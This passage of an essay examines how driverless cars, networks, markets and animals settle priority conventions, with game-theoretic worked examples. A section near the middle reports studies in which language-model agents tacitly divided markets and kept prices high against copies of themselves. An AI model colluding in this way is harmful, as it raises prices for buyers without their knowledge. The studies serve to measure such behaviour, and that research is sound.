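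Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) remains a common starting point. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies it from the viewpoint of a single car, because that car doesn't control the other cars.

### Reading motion or exchanging messages

Cars can settle priority by watching each other move. Killing and his colleagues trained simulated cars to do this on a narrow street, without messages or a controller. Each car had a level of cooperativeness. At the low end, it was rewarded only for its own progress, and at the high end, its reward didn't depend on which car went first. Neither car could observe the other's level, so each had to infer it from several successive observations of the other's movement. The cars learned to go when they saw the other slow down and to wait when they saw it drive into the gap.

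Both cars got through in more than 99% of the meetings. Pairs did worst when both cars were very uncooperative or both were very cooperative. Killing told Tech Briefs that cars concerned only with safety would both pull over. The cars in his study couldn't reverse, so it doesn't cover the situation the Cybercab faced in either Austin encounter.

This approach needs no new equipment and could eventually work with human drivers, though Killing had tested it only between automated cars. Identical cars also have much less difficulty than in the one-shot contest, because they can see who moves first. Suppose two stopped cars each wait a random time of up to 3 seconds before starting, and each takes 0.3 seconds to notice that the other has started. They will start within 0.3 seconds of each other 19% of the time, then stop and try again. Within three attempts, more than 99% of such meetings will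 have a clear winner.

The method depends on both companies using similar delays. A car that never waits will go first nine times out of ten against one that follows the method, so each company has a reason to shorten its delay. If both cut the maximum to 0.3 seconds, neither car will detect the other in time and they will start together every time.

The argument for having cars exchange messages is that watching each other isn't enough when companies design their software separately. 凤凰网 blamed the October encounter on each car having only its own sensors and algorithm, and no way to negotiate priority with another brand. Human drivers would have used eye contact or a gesture. Messages would be most useful in a queue, where the car that has to reverse first may not be able to see why. If several cars shared their positions and plans, they could detect a circular chain that none of them could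 see alone.

However, a standard for right of way would need both a common message format and a rule for deciding from the messages which car goes first. The engineering body SAE International distinguishes between cars that share their status, cars that share their intentions, and cars that seek agreement on a plan. Two cars that both broadcast "I am going" have shared their intentions but will still clash without such a rule.

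Two cars can fairly decide at random which goes first, even if neither trusts the other. Each car picks 0 or 1, encrypts its choice and sends it to the other, and they reveal their choices only after both encrypted messages have arrived. If the numbers match, the northbound car goes first, and otherwise the southbound car does. As long as one car picks at random, the other has an even chance of going first whatever it picks, so it can't gain by choosing a particular number, as it could if the higher number won.

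The main weakness of messages is that they help only when both cars have the radios to exchange them, and most cars on the road have human drivers and no such radio. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, proposed in 2017 to require these radios in new cars and withdrew the proposal in 2023. Federal rules that took effect in February 2025 set aside radio spectrum for vehicles to communicate, but they don't require anyone to install the equipment or agree on who goes first. Three robotaxi companies in one city could adopt a common system much sooner than the whole car industry, because each controls its own fleet.

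A federal standard could require driverless cars to follow a shared right-of-way convention. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, reported that in July 2026 NHTSA said it was speeding up work on the first national performance standards for automated vehicles. He argued that the standards should cover exceptional situations and define the powers of remote workers who help stuck cars. His examples include emergency crews, temporary traffic control and blocked lanes, but not two robotaxis from different companies that meet head on.

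When two driverless cars meet on a narrow, flat street, a written tiebreaker is probably a better first step than messages between cars or better prediction. The rule could be that the car nearer to a passing place backs up, with a second cue, such as compass direction, for ties. This would settle who yields on flat streets, as California's hill rule does on slopes. In most two-car meetings, driverless cars could follow the rule with the sensors they already have, and human drivers could follow it too. Cars could then reserve messages for queues and for places where parked cars hide the gap.

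## Priority in computer networks and markets

Programs were competing for radio channels, internet links and trades decades before the first robotaxi. Engineers and economists have measured these contests in far more detail than anyone has measured encounters between driverless cars. In these contests, some agents with a strong incentive to get around a priority rule stop yielding, while others obey the rule and compete over the cue that decides who goes first.

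### Random waits on Wi-Fi

Two phones on the same Wi-Fi network compete for the channel whenever both have data to send, like the radios that Cigler and Faltings studied. *Windowed Backoff Algorithms for WiFi* (2020) describes how they decide which transmits first. A phone listens until the channel has been quiet for a short fixed period, then picks a random number, counts down from it and transmits at zero. If no acknowledgement comes back in time, the phone treats this as a collision and starts again, picking its number from a range twice as wide.

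In *Is Collision-Free Backoff Worth It in Wi-Fi?*, Yousefi, Wilhelmi and Bellalta (2026) simulated a version of Wi-Fi backoff in which each device picks a random number from 0 to 15 and counts down from it before transmitting. Each count lasts 9 millionths of a second. If one phone picks 4 and another picks 9, the first starts transmitting after four counts. The second hears it, pauses with five counts left and resumes when the channel is free. If both pick the same number, which happens one time in 16, they collide. Each then picks from 0 to 31, so they collide again only one time in 32. The range can double with each further collision, up to 0 to 1,023, and returns to 0 to 15 after a successful transmission.

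A random number determines which phone transmits first, and that phone then keeps the channel under an owner-first rule. ALOHA, in which radios transmit at random, has no owner-first rule.

Doubling the range matters most when many devices are competing to send. When 30 devices always had data to send, 53% of attempts collided and the network carried 519 megabits per second. Without doubling, 97% of attempts collided and the network carried 262 megabits per second. The collisions did relatively little harm because each device sent a short request before its data, so a collision wasted only about a ninth of the time a full transmission takes.

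A device yields when it widens its range, and it can gain by not widening it. Yousefi and colleagues mixed ordinary devices with others using a proposed scheme that never widens the range. The devices using the scheme delivered 99% of their packets within 5 to 7 milliseconds, compared with 16 to 20 for the ordinary devices. The ordinary devices did no worse than before, but the channel still had capacity to spare.

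Phones also have an incentive to start with a shorter range, just as driverless cars have an incentive to use a shorter random delay. A phone that always picks from 0 to 3 goes first in 84% of fresh draws against one that picks from 0 to 15, and the two still collide only one time in 16. If both pick from 0 to 3, they collide one time in four. The procedure itself does not penalize the first phone to shorten its range.

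Devices could avoid most collisions by settling into a schedule. In one scheme, a device that has just transmitted successfully always waits seven counts before transmitting again, so up to eight devices can repeat a cycle in which each has its own slot. This convention forms without a coordinator, but it rarely lasted in realistic traffic. At least 93% of the time, devices other than the access point fell back to a random wait before using their fixed one, almost always because they had run out of data and left the cycle. Fixed waits can also recreate the symmetry problem. Under another scheme, two devices that had collided on a quiet network often reused the same wait and collided again. Random waiting is less orderly, but it works for devices that send data intermittently.

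### Yielding on a shared internet link

Senders on a shared internet link also have to yield to one another. Packets that arrive faster than the link can carry them wait in a queue, and the router drops any that don't fit. Reno, an older method of controlling the sending rate, treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion and halves the amount of data it has in transit. CUBIC, a later method, cuts it less sharply. Both then increase it again until the next loss.

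In 2016 Google published BBR, a congestion control algorithm that sets its sending rate by estimating how much the link can carry. Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control*, worked out what happens when it competes with older algorithms such as Reno and CUBIC. For one round trip in every eight, BBR sends 25% faster than its estimate. On a full link, this makes every sender lose packets. Reno and CUBIC senders slow down in response, but BBR doesn't. It has just delivered more data than before, so it raises its estimate and repeats the process.

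BBR stops gaining only when it reaches a cap on the amount of data in transit, which is twice its estimated rate multiplied by its estimated round-trip time. Suppose one BBR sender shares a link with a long, full queue, and let p be the share that belongs to all the other senders. BBR's estimated rate is then a fraction 1 − p of the link. To measure the round trip, it almost stops sending every ten seconds or so, but the others' packets still fill a fraction p of the queue. Its cap therefore works out at 2p(1 − p) of the queue, while its own packets take up 1 − p. It stops growing when

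2p(1 − p) = 1 − p, so p = 1/2.

This equation doesn't include the number of other senders, so BBR can take about half the link whether it competes with one or sixteen. When Ware and colleagues doubled the cap, the model predicted a 75% share, and BBR's measured share rose to about that level.

In tests with the normal cap, one BBR sender took 35 to 40% of a link that it shared with 16 CUBIC senders, when an equal share would have been about 6%. Ware and colleagues expected BBR to take the whole link without the cap. Google had added the cap to cope with delayed acknowledgements, so its effect on BBR's share was largely accidental.

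In *BBR v2*, Google engineers Cardwell, Cheng and colleagues (2019) listed low throughput for competing Reno and CUBIC senders among the faults of BBR's first version. In *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno*, Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) later tested all three versions of BBR against a single sender using an older method.

| Version | Response to lost packets | Share of the link |
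|---|---|---|
| BBR v1 (2016) | Ignores them | More than equal with small buffers, less with large ones |
| BBR v2 (2019) | Slows down | Usually less than equal |
| BBR v3 (2023) | Keeps testing for capacity until losses pass a threshold | Close to equal with small buffers, less than equal against CUBIC with large ones |

The first version of Google's congestion control algorithm, BBR, yielded too little to competing traffic, the second yielded too much, and the third fell in between. How BBR shares bandwidth still depends on the network. Sarpkaya and colleagues cite another experiment, with longer round-trip times, in which the third version dominated CUBIC, a widely used alternative, when buffers were small.

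Nobody on the link enforces this restraint. A CUBIC sender can't punish a sender that ignores losses, because CUBIC slows down when it detects losses. A router could give each sender a separate queue, but it would then be acting as a controller. The main check on BBR seems to have been that outsiders could measure its behaviour and one company could change it. That check is weaker when many small developers each write their own software.

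The first premise of the argument for conventions, that a clash is worse than yielding, is also doubtful here. A sender can retransmit a lost packet, so continuing to send may be worthwhile even when others do the same. When BBR v1 senders competed with one another over small buffers, they lost many packets and shared the link unevenly, but their data still arrived.

### Speed races on stock exchanges

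Most stock exchanges give priority first to the best price and then to the earliest order at that price. If two traders each offer to buy 100 shares at £10, the next seller at that price trades with whichever offer arrived first. This is an owner-first rule, since each trader in effect owns a place in the queue. The exchange enforces the rule with its own clock, so exchanges provide no evidence that such a rule would arise without a controller, though they do show how traders behave under one.

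Suppose a trading firm is offering shares at £10 when news raises their value to £10.01. The firm sends a message to cancel its offer while other firms send orders to buy at the old price. The exchange processes the messages in the order they arrive, so a firm that is slightly slower than its rivals gets nothing. Economists call this a latency race, where latency is the delay before a message arrives.

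Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) measured these races on the London Stock Exchange in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. Ordinary trading records show only the winners. According to *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, they used 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015, which also included failed attempts to trade or cancel.

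Aquilina and colleagues reported about one race per minute for each share in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. Races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and accounted for about 20% of trading volume. Six firms were responsible for more than 80% of the wins and losses. A typical race was worth about half of the smallest permitted price step. Even so, the researchers estimated that races add about £5 to the cost of every £100,000 traded, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in stock markets worldwide.

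One solution, which Budish and others proposed in 2015, is the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders over a short interval and then matches them all at a single price. Suppose an exchange held an auction every tenth of a second. A firm with a lead of 10 millionths of a second would benefit only if the news arrived in the last 10 millionths of a second of the interval, which happens one time in 10,000. Otherwise its rivals' orders would reach the same auction, and the firms would have to compete on price.

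Aquilina and colleagues estimated that a market design without these races would cut investors' cost of trading immediately by 17%. However, *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (Capponi and Zhu, 2025) notes the concern that exchanges resist such reforms because they earn money from selling fast connections. An owner-first rule can therefore last partly because someone profits from the race to become the owner.

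### Bidding for position on a blockchain

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that a network of computers adds to in batches called blocks. The order of transactions within a block can be worth money, because only the first trader to act on a pricing mistake profits from it. On the Ethereum blockchain in 2018, the computers that assembled blocks, called miners, generally put the transactions with the highest fees first. Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) recorded in *Flash Boys 2.0* how trading bots competed under this rule.

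In November 2018 a trader, probably through a typing error, offered to buy a token at ten times the market rate. Filling the order was worth about $267. Two bots competed for it by repeatedly raising the fees they offered, placing 42 and 43 bids within about 13 seconds. A miner had already chosen bids from around the fifth second, so later bids had no effect. The winner paid about $5, and the loser paid about $1.50 for a transaction that achieved nothing. The last bid was about 66 times the winning one. If that transaction had used as much computation as the winner's, its fee would have exceeded the value of the trade.

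Winners usually kept most of the money even when another bot competed. Daian and colleagues suspected that bots were cooperating without any agreement, at the miners' expense. They also warned that if positions were valuable enough, miners would have a reason to rewrite earlier blocks and take the profits themselves.

Arbitrum, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, used to process transactions in order of arrival. Small random delays affected which transaction arrived first, so traders sent many copies of the same one to improve their chances. In April 2025 Arbitrum introduced an auction called Timeboost. Each minute, the highest bidder gets to use an express lane and pays the second-highest bid. Everyone else's transactions wait an extra fifth of a second.

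Capponi and Zhu compared Arbitrum with four similar networks for two months before and after Arbitrum introduced the auction. Repeated transactions on Arbitrum fell by 0.7 standard deviations relative to the other networks, and the platform's revenue rose by about the same amount. In a separate analysis of Arbitrum alone, repeated transactions fell by roughly 36 to 44% after adjustments for trading volume and fees. The comparison makes it more likely that the auction caused the drop, but five networks is a small sample.

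*The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2025) reaches a less favourable conclusion from data that run to April 2026. Three companies won 99.74% of the auctions, and 30% of express-lane transactions failed. Across the whole network, the failure rate fell only from 13.8% to 12.6%. Messias and Ferreira Torres argue that the auction moved wasted attempts into the express lane. Their findings don't contradict Capponi and Zhu's, because traders could have sent fewer duplicates but still often arrived too late for their transactions to succeed.

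The revenue gain was less durable. *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution* (Mamageishvili, Schlegel and Taslimi, 2026) reports that on 12 February 2026 the two leading bidders, Wintermute and Selini Capital, stopped bidding or sharply reduced their bids. They began buying access from a reseller called Kairos, which then won most of the auctions. The average price paid fell from 62.7% of the highest bid to 14.8%. Arbitrum responded by raising its minimum price, but for a time nobody would pay it, and a week later Arbitrum lowered it again.

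Mamageishvili and colleagues found that the same two companies remained dominant under reselling and that their estimated trading profits were broadly similar. Weaker competition therefore explains the change better than any improvement from letting more traders use the express lane and find more profitable trades. The researchers found no evidence of an explicit agreement. They also couldn't see what the two companies paid Kairos, so it is unclear who gained the money that Arbitrum lost.

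### Dividing a market at the buyers' expense

Two sellers that want the same contract are also in a contest, in which bidding low amounts to pressing on and bidding high to yielding. When both bid low, they lose much of their profit, but the buyer gets a good price. A convention that decides which seller has priority therefore protects the sellers' profit at the buyer's expense.

American makers of electrical equipment used such a convention in the 1950s. Time's *Corporations* describes a "phase of the moon" system that set when each company would bid low or high, so that they took turns winning. Executives also met to fix prices and divide up markets "as if they were personal property". The moon was a good signal because everyone could see it and no company could change it. But the companies still needed an agreement. According to the Ohio Attorney General's *Legal Corner*, five companies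 met 25 times between November 1958 and October 1959.

A rotation like this is harder to sustain than right of way. Suppose a contract costs 100 to fulfil and two companies take turns winning at 120. A company that bids 119 out of turn gains 19 immediately, whereas a newcomer that presses on against an owner on the narrow street gets −3. The company has a reason to wait only if it expects that bidding out of turn would lose it more than 19 later. If its rival then abandons the rotation and competition removes the profit, the company loses the 20 it would have earned from the next contract. With five companies, its next turn could be several contracts away, so it is more tempted to bid out of turn.

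The government ended the scheme by prosecuting the participants. *RIGGED PRICES*, a newspaper report from April 1961, said that a judge had fined 29 companies and 44 executives $1,924,500 and that seven officials had spent more than four weeks in jail. *Time* estimated that customers' claims for damages could reach $1.7 billion. The convention had solved the sellers' coordination problem at the expense of cities and federal agencies that had no part in it.

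Language models may be able to divide markets without meeting to arrange it. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes an experiment in which models ran companies and decided how much of several goods to produce. Each model competed with copies of itself, and the companies came to specialise in different goods.

Companies can earn more by dividing markets than by competing in all of them. Suppose two companies can each make two goods at no cost, and the price of each good is 12 minus the total amount produced. If they compete in both, each makes 4 units of each good, the price is 4, and each company earns 32. If each makes a different good, it produces 6 units, the price rises to 6, and it earns 36. Buyers pay 50% more per unit. As with the rotation, a company could gain at first by breaking the arrangement, because it could earn an extra 9 by making 3 units of its rival's good.

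Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested language models and conventional learning programs as sellers of identical products, where buyers always choose the lower price. Competition should push prices in this market down almost to cost, and most of the conventional programs ended up there. The outcome for language models depended on how they received information and set prices. When they received the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round, they kept prices high against copies of themselves. Prices moved towards the competitive level when the models instead received a summary of their own profits and chose a mix of prices for the next 25 rounds.

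Bichler and colleagues paired the two approaches, with the second model updating every round without access to its rival's prices. The models took on different roles. The first set a high price, and the second learned to charge slightly less and took the sales. Occasionally the first cut its price to make some sales, then raised it again. This resembles irregular turn-taking, because the more expensive seller sells nothing in any given round. Both prices could stay above cost.

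The experiments don't isolate what kept prices high, since the two approaches differed in several ways. A full record of a rival's prices might help a model learn when that rival will hold back, just as arrival order helps a car predict who will yield. Two copies of UCB, a much simpler learning program, also kept prices near the maximum, so high prices don't require a language model.

### Contests over the cue

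A priority rule ends one contest but can start another over the cue itself, as when cars speed up to arrive first. Capponi and Zhu's model shows how much of the benefit this second contest can use up. Each trader pays for effort, such as faster equipment or extra copies of a transaction, and its chance of being first equals its share of everyone's effort. If N identical traders compete for a prize worth V, their total spending is

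V × (N − 1) / N.

Suppose two cars could improve their chances of being the owner in this way. With V = 4, each would spend 1, and the average payoff under owner-first would fall from 2 to 1. If ten traders competed for the same prize, they would spend 3.6 in total and average 0.04 each.

The loss is even greater if the agent that spends the most always arrives first. In equilibrium, two identical cars would then together spend the whole value of the prize on average, leaving each with a payoff of 0. Each would get 0.5 if they ignored arrival order and decided at random whether to press on. A convention can therefore be stable and prevent every clash, yet leave the agents worse off than they would be without one.

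Trading firms' spending on slightly faster cables produces little of value to anyone else, whereas an auction payment goes to the platform. This is the best argument for Timeboost, but it also gives bidders a reason to stop competing, as they did in 2026.

| Cue | How an agent can influence it | Main cost of competing over it |
|---|---|---|
| Random wait on Wi-Fi | Choose from a shorter range | More collisions |
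| Arrival time at an exchange | Buy a faster connection | Spending on speed |
| Fee for a place in a block | Raise its bid | Payments to miners, including by losers |
| Auctioned head start | Raise its bid | Payments to the platform |
| Phase of the moon | It can't | None |

Using a cue that no agent can influence avoids a race, but agents can still compete over which of them it favors. The electrical companies couldn't change the phases of the moon, but each would have preferred a rotation that gave it priority in more of those phases.

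## When conventions break down, and what holds them up

### When the prize is worth more than the fight

Agents yield under a right-of-way convention because fighting would leave them worse off. This holds on the narrow street, where a car gains only V = 4 by passing first but loses C = 10 if it is beaten in a clash. If V were 12, a newcomer facing an owner that pressed on would average 1 by pressing on too and 0 by yielding. Against a car that yielded, it would get 12 by pressing on and 5 by yielding. Pressing on would be its best move whatever the other car did, so no cue could settle the contest. Both cars would press on every time and average 1, although owner-first would have given them an average of 6.

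A fine of more than 1 for newcomers that press on would make owner-first stable again, but someone has to detect the offence and collect the fine. Dividing the prize can also restore stability, and it needs no authority. Suppose the 12 is the value of a full day at a charging bay. If agents expect a claim to lapse after a third of a day, each contest is worth 4, and a newcomer does better to yield as long as a clash still costs 10. Grafen makes a similar point about male lions, which may settle access to a female by ownership. Mating is vital to a male, but a single contest decides access to only one female.

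When only one side has a great deal at stake, the other can still yield. If passing first is worth 30 to an ambulance, it averages 10 by pressing on against an ordinary owner that does the same. The owner should therefore give way and get 0 instead of −3, but it has to know that it is facing an ambulance. A siren signals this, but only as long as ordinary cars can't use one.

### Agents with nothing to lose

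An agent also has more reason to fight when it will probably do badly even if it yields. Male fig wasps fight dangerously over the females in their fig, and Leimar and McNamara report that, across species, injuries are worse where fewer females emerge. A male that will have few chances to mate after the fight loses little by risking death.

Grafen called this the desperado effect and argued that respect for ownership can cause it. Suppose that territories last a long time, animals need one to breed, and vacancies are rare. If every animal respects ownership, one without a territory will probably never breed, so even a fatal fight leaves it hardly worse off than retreating would. Respect for ownership also makes a territory more valuable, because whoever wins it will keep it. The convention therefore raises V and lowers C, and it fails once V exceeds C. An owner's greater strength doesn't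 prevent this, since an animal with no other chance of breeding should fight even if it will probably lose.

Suppose two cars want the same charging bay, which is worth 4, and the loser of a clash runs flat and needs a tow, which costs it 10. With even odds of winning, a car averages −3 by fighting. Yielding is better if the car can always charge elsewhere, because it then gets 0. When bays are scarce, however, a car that yields may run flat anyway. Fighting becomes better once the chance of that passes 30%. At 50%, for example, yielding averages −5.

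Grafen called a cue divisive if respecting it puts some individuals on the losing side for life. Adult body size is divisive because the smallest animal loses every contest. Giving way to older animals is not divisive, because a young animal that survives will eventually be the older one, and it would lose that future by dying in a fight. Giving way to younger animals would be divisive, since an old animal never becomes young again.

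Among vehicles, the rule "the larger one goes first" is divisive, while arrival order usually isn't, unless one fleet nearly always arrives second. A cue that gives everyone a turn removes the problem only if agents value their later turns. A program trained to maximize its reward on a single trip has no reason to yield on that trip for the sake of a later one.

Kokko and colleagues pointed out that an owner about to lose its territory can be as desperate as the intruder. Desperation gives both sides more reason to fight, so it alone doesn't determine who should yield. In their model, constant fighting was stable when owners lived long and animals without a territory died quickly and rarely found one. Full respect for owners was stable when owners often died of other causes and fighting was dangerous. A convention can also weaken without disappearing, since the model allowed for partial respect,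 in which owners always defended and intruders challenged them only some of the time.

The speckled wood butterfly offers slight evidence of the desperado effect. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* found that males became bolder after losing a contest, while winners didn't change. Animals usually become less bold after losing, and the researchers suggested that something like the desperado effect might explain the difference. But these losers could look for another, perhaps smaller, patch of sunlight, so they weren't permanently excluded from territory.

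A few desperate agents could also give the others a reason to fight. *Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?* describes a model in which people below a certain level of resources take risks because failure would make little difference to them. Violence also signals toughness, which lowers the risk of being exploited, so people who aren't desperate may use it to protect themselves.

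### Misread roles

Suppose each car independently mistakes its role with probability ε. If neither car is mistaken, or both are, exactly one goes. If only the newcomer is mistaken, both press on, and if only the owner is mistaken, both yield. Clashes and standoffs therefore each occur at a rate of ε(1 − ε). A clash gives each car 5 less than the usual average of 2, and a standoff gives it 1 less, so the average payoff is

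2 − 6ε(1 − ε).

With ε = 0.1, this gives the average of 1.46 mentioned earlier.

Whether cars should still follow owner-first depends on what each can expect from the other. A car that believes it is the owner may be right and meet a newcomer that is mistaken, or it may be mistaken and meet an owner that is right. In both cases the other car presses on. If each car is the owner half the time, the combined probability is 2ε(1 − ε). The car should press on only if this is below p, the rate at which pressing on and yielding pay equally. A car that believes it is the newcomer expects the other to press on with probability 1 − 2ε(1 − ε), and it should yield only if this is above p. Owner-first therefore remains an equilibrium when

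2ε(1 − ε) < p and 2ε(1 − ε) < 1 − p.

On the street p is 1/2, so the rule survives any error rate below 50%. With other payoffs, it breaks down at much lower error rates. In the table, C stays at 10 and d at 1.

| Value of passing first (V) | p | Error rate at which owner-first fails | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 14.6% | Owners do better by yielding |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | Cars are only guessing |
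| 7 | 75% | 14.6% | Newcomers do better by pressing on |
| 9 | 92% | 4.4% | Newcomers do better by pressing on |
| 9.9 | 99% | 0.4% | Newcomers do better by pressing on |

When V is 9, a newcomer that clashes with an owner averages −0.5, only slightly less than the 0 it gets by yielding, so even a small chance that the owner has misread its role can make pressing on worthwhile. If cars misread their roles 5% of the time, a car that believes it is the newcomer averages 0.40 by pressing on and 0.33 by yielding. Keeping the convention stable in high-value contests therefore requires much better sensors or a cue that is harder to misread.

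Mistakes that only newcomers make have a different effect. Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt (2014), in *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited*, found that owner-first can be stable under a wider range of conditions if newcomers sometimes believe they are the owners. The street example shows one possible reason why such mistakes favour owner-first over newcomer-first. If V is 9 and owners are never mistaken, newcomer-first fails once newcomers misread their role about 4% of the time, because cars that believe they are owners are supposed to yield, and a few of the cars they meet will be yielding too. Owner-first lasts until the error rate reaches about 85%, even though every such mistake causes a clash. Mesterton-Gibbons and colleagues concluded that confusion over ownership partly explains why newcomer-first is so rare in nature.

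Cars could also yield whenever they are unsure of their role. If both are unsure, the result is a standoff, which is much less harmful on the street than a clash. But other companies would then gain by making their cars' arrival times harder to judge.

### Agents that never yield

A car that never yields gets an average payoff of only 0.5 among owner-first cars that can't tell it from the rest. If they can recognise it, they do better to yield even when they arrived first, because they get 0 instead of −3. The car that never yields then gets 4 every time. A company's logo could be enough to identify such a car, if everyone knew that the company's software never yielded.

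The advantage of never yielding shrinks as more cars adopt the policy. Let h be the share of cars that never yield, and suppose the rest yield to them and follow owner-first among themselves. Cars that never yield average 4 − 7h, and the others average 2 − 2h. The two averages are equal when h is 40%, where 16% of meetings end in a clash and every car averages 1.2, compared with 2 if they all followed owner-first. Even with good brakes, two cars that never yield could end up nose to nose, as robotaxis in Austin already have.

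Making cars anonymous would remove the advantage of a reputation for stubbornness. But companies are unlikely to give up their branding, so it is probably more practical to penalize the company whose car lacked priority in any clash. The penalty has to cover blocking the road as well as collisions, or a company could let its cars press on without priority at little risk.

### Agents that always yield

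The opposite policy invites exploitation. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) used game theory to analyse how pedestrians and driverless cars would interact. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball explained that pedestrians today usually yield to cars even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose in a collision and the driver might be inattentive or drunk. A driverless car with enough room to brake removes most of that danger, so pedestrians can step out in front of it.

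Even a tiny risk of being hit can keep a pedestrian on the kerb. Someone who would give up a million seconds (about 12 days) to avoid being hit should wait 10 seconds rather than accept more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of it. If carmakers convince people that the chance is lower than that, pedestrians will gain by going first every time. According to UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball's model suggests that having to give way could slow driverless cars in cities and hold back their adoption. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* notes that the argument assumes pedestrians can tell which cars are driverless. That was a serious objection when such cars were rare, but today's robotaxis are easy to recognise.

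Some people have already tested how far they can go. In September 2026, Carscoops' *PSA* described a video of a man who hid behind a pole and jumped out in front of a Tesla Cybercab. He interfered with it several times, and it stopped each time, delaying a human driver behind it.

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cut-ins by human drivers in front of a Waymo with 3,172 in front of other human-driven cars nearby. The median gap was 7.58 m in front of the Waymo and 9.57 m in front of the other cars. Gaps below 10 m were more common with the Waymo (68% compared with 52%), but gaps below 5 m were less common (9% compared with 14%).

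Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may be taking advantage of a car that will give way, or they may have learned that it brakes reliably and that a smaller gap is safe enough. A third possibility is that drivers needed less room, because a faster car pulls away after merging. Those who cut in front of the Waymo were typically travelling 6.9 km/h faster than it, compared with 3.8 km/h for the other group. The researchers repeated the comparison among vehicles travelling at similar speeds and still found a difference of nearly 2 m, but they don't report matching the two cars' relative speed. The study shows that people drive differently around Waymos, but it is only weak evidence of deliberate bullying.

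One proposed remedy is a car that occasionally refuses to yield. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested this with a model that divides an approach into short turns, in which the car and the pedestrian each choose to go slowly or quickly. The model works backwards from the point where their paths cross to calculate how often each should slow down at every distance. Both become more likely to yield as they get closer, but neither is ever certain to. When only one slows down, the other goes first.

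In the trial, 27 volunteers each made 20 crossings in front of a real vehicle. It moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, the volunteers had to take small steps, and a passenger could stop it immediately. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts, although the experimenter adjusted the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contests close. The model fitted their behaviour best when a collision counted as a loss of only three seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that the volunteers were partly avoiding an uncomfortable closeness. If so, a car could discourage people without endangering them.

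The trial shows that people will sometimes yield to such a car at very low speed. It didn't include a car that always yielded for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the threat affected their behaviour. The safety passenger had to make three emergency stops, and the volunteers involved said they had deliberately tested him and wouldn't have been so aggressive otherwise. This matters because a threat is much weaker when people know that someone will stop it from being carried out.

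Selective resistance has a different weakness, which is that it rewards aggressive drivers. *Anti-bullying Adaptive Cruise Control* (2024) describes a system that stops cautious and average drivers from cutting in but yields to aggressive ones for safety. This protects the car's place in most encounters, but other drivers could learn to imitate the aggressive ones.

Cities could also change the streets or the law. Scientific American outlines a future with more fences and barriers, in which pedestrians who step out illegally are liable for accidents. These changes would help driverless cars but leave pedestrians less free to cross. People might also keep driving themselves, because they would get through traffic faster than in a driverless car.

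### Defence that pays by discouraging others

An owner that fights back may lose more in the fight than it saves. If an intruder takes T when nobody resists and S when the owner resists, defence leaves the owner better off in that encounter only if T − S is more than C₀, what the owner loses by fighting. In *Punish the thief*, Hinsch and Komdeur (2017) showed that defence can still evolve when this condition fails, provided that intruders learn which owners fight and avoid them.

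Suppose an intruder takes 4 whether or not the owner resists, and each fight costs the owner 3. An owner that resists half the time and loses something to intruders at 40% of their opportunities has an average loss of

0.4 × (4 + 0.5 × 3) = 2.2.

If resisting 60% of the time cuts successful intrusions to 35%, the average loss falls to 0.35 × 5.8, or about 2.03. The owner benefits even though it never recovers anything in a fight. If intruders ignored its behaviour, resisting more often would only add to its losses.

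Intruders have no reason to pay attention to owners' behaviour when all owners behave alike, so an ownership convention needs some variation among owners to start. If some owners happen to fight more, intruders benefit from being wary, which in turn makes fighting more worthwhile for owners. Hinsch and Komdeur simulated 1,000 animals over 20,000 generations, half with territories and half without. At the start, owners never resisted and intruders ignored their behaviour. Without learning, defence evolved only when fights did very little harm. When intruders could learn from earlier attacks, it evolved even when fights were much more harmful, and even if resisting never reduced what an intruder took. Where fighting was too harmful for most owners, adding 10% of tough individuals that suffered a fifth of the usual harm was enough to establish ownership.

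The model applies to resources that an owner and an intruder can share, such as food in a territory, not to the takeover of a whole territory. It therefore fits a radio channel or an internet link better than a narrow street. Agents would need to recognise one another across meetings and remember who had resisted. A program that changed its name would no longer be matched to its record, and an update could suddenly make the record useless.

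Companies have an advantage over animals in defending a convention because thousands of cars can share one program. One car's resistance protects every car that runs the same software if other fleets learn from it. But the passengers in that car bear the danger and delay, while the company gets most of the benefit. Resistance is easier to justify between trading programs, where the company risks only its own money.

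### Reputation, and why more information can hurt

Defence is especially hard to sustain when the intruder acts first. A car that can still brake for a newcomer gets 0 by stopping and −3 by pressing on, so its threat to press on isn't credible. Ulrich Berger and Hannelore De Silva modelled this problem in *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*. A challenger either takes the defender's property or respects it, and if the challenger takes it, the defender can yield or fight. Before deciding, the challenger can give up a small part of its payoff to learn about the defender's past.

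Deterrence often evolves when challengers can see only how a defender responded to its last challenge. If the defender fought, challengers that check will leave it alone, so its reputation for toughness can last for many meetings. As more defenders become willing to fight, checking isn't worth the effort, and challengers respect everyone's property without it. In one simulation with 10,000 agents, about 70% of challengers ended up doing this and about 20% still checked.

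A detailed record undermines deterrence. On the street's scale, where the prize is worth 4 and a fight averages −3, a challenger that knows how often a defender fights should respect it if the rate is above

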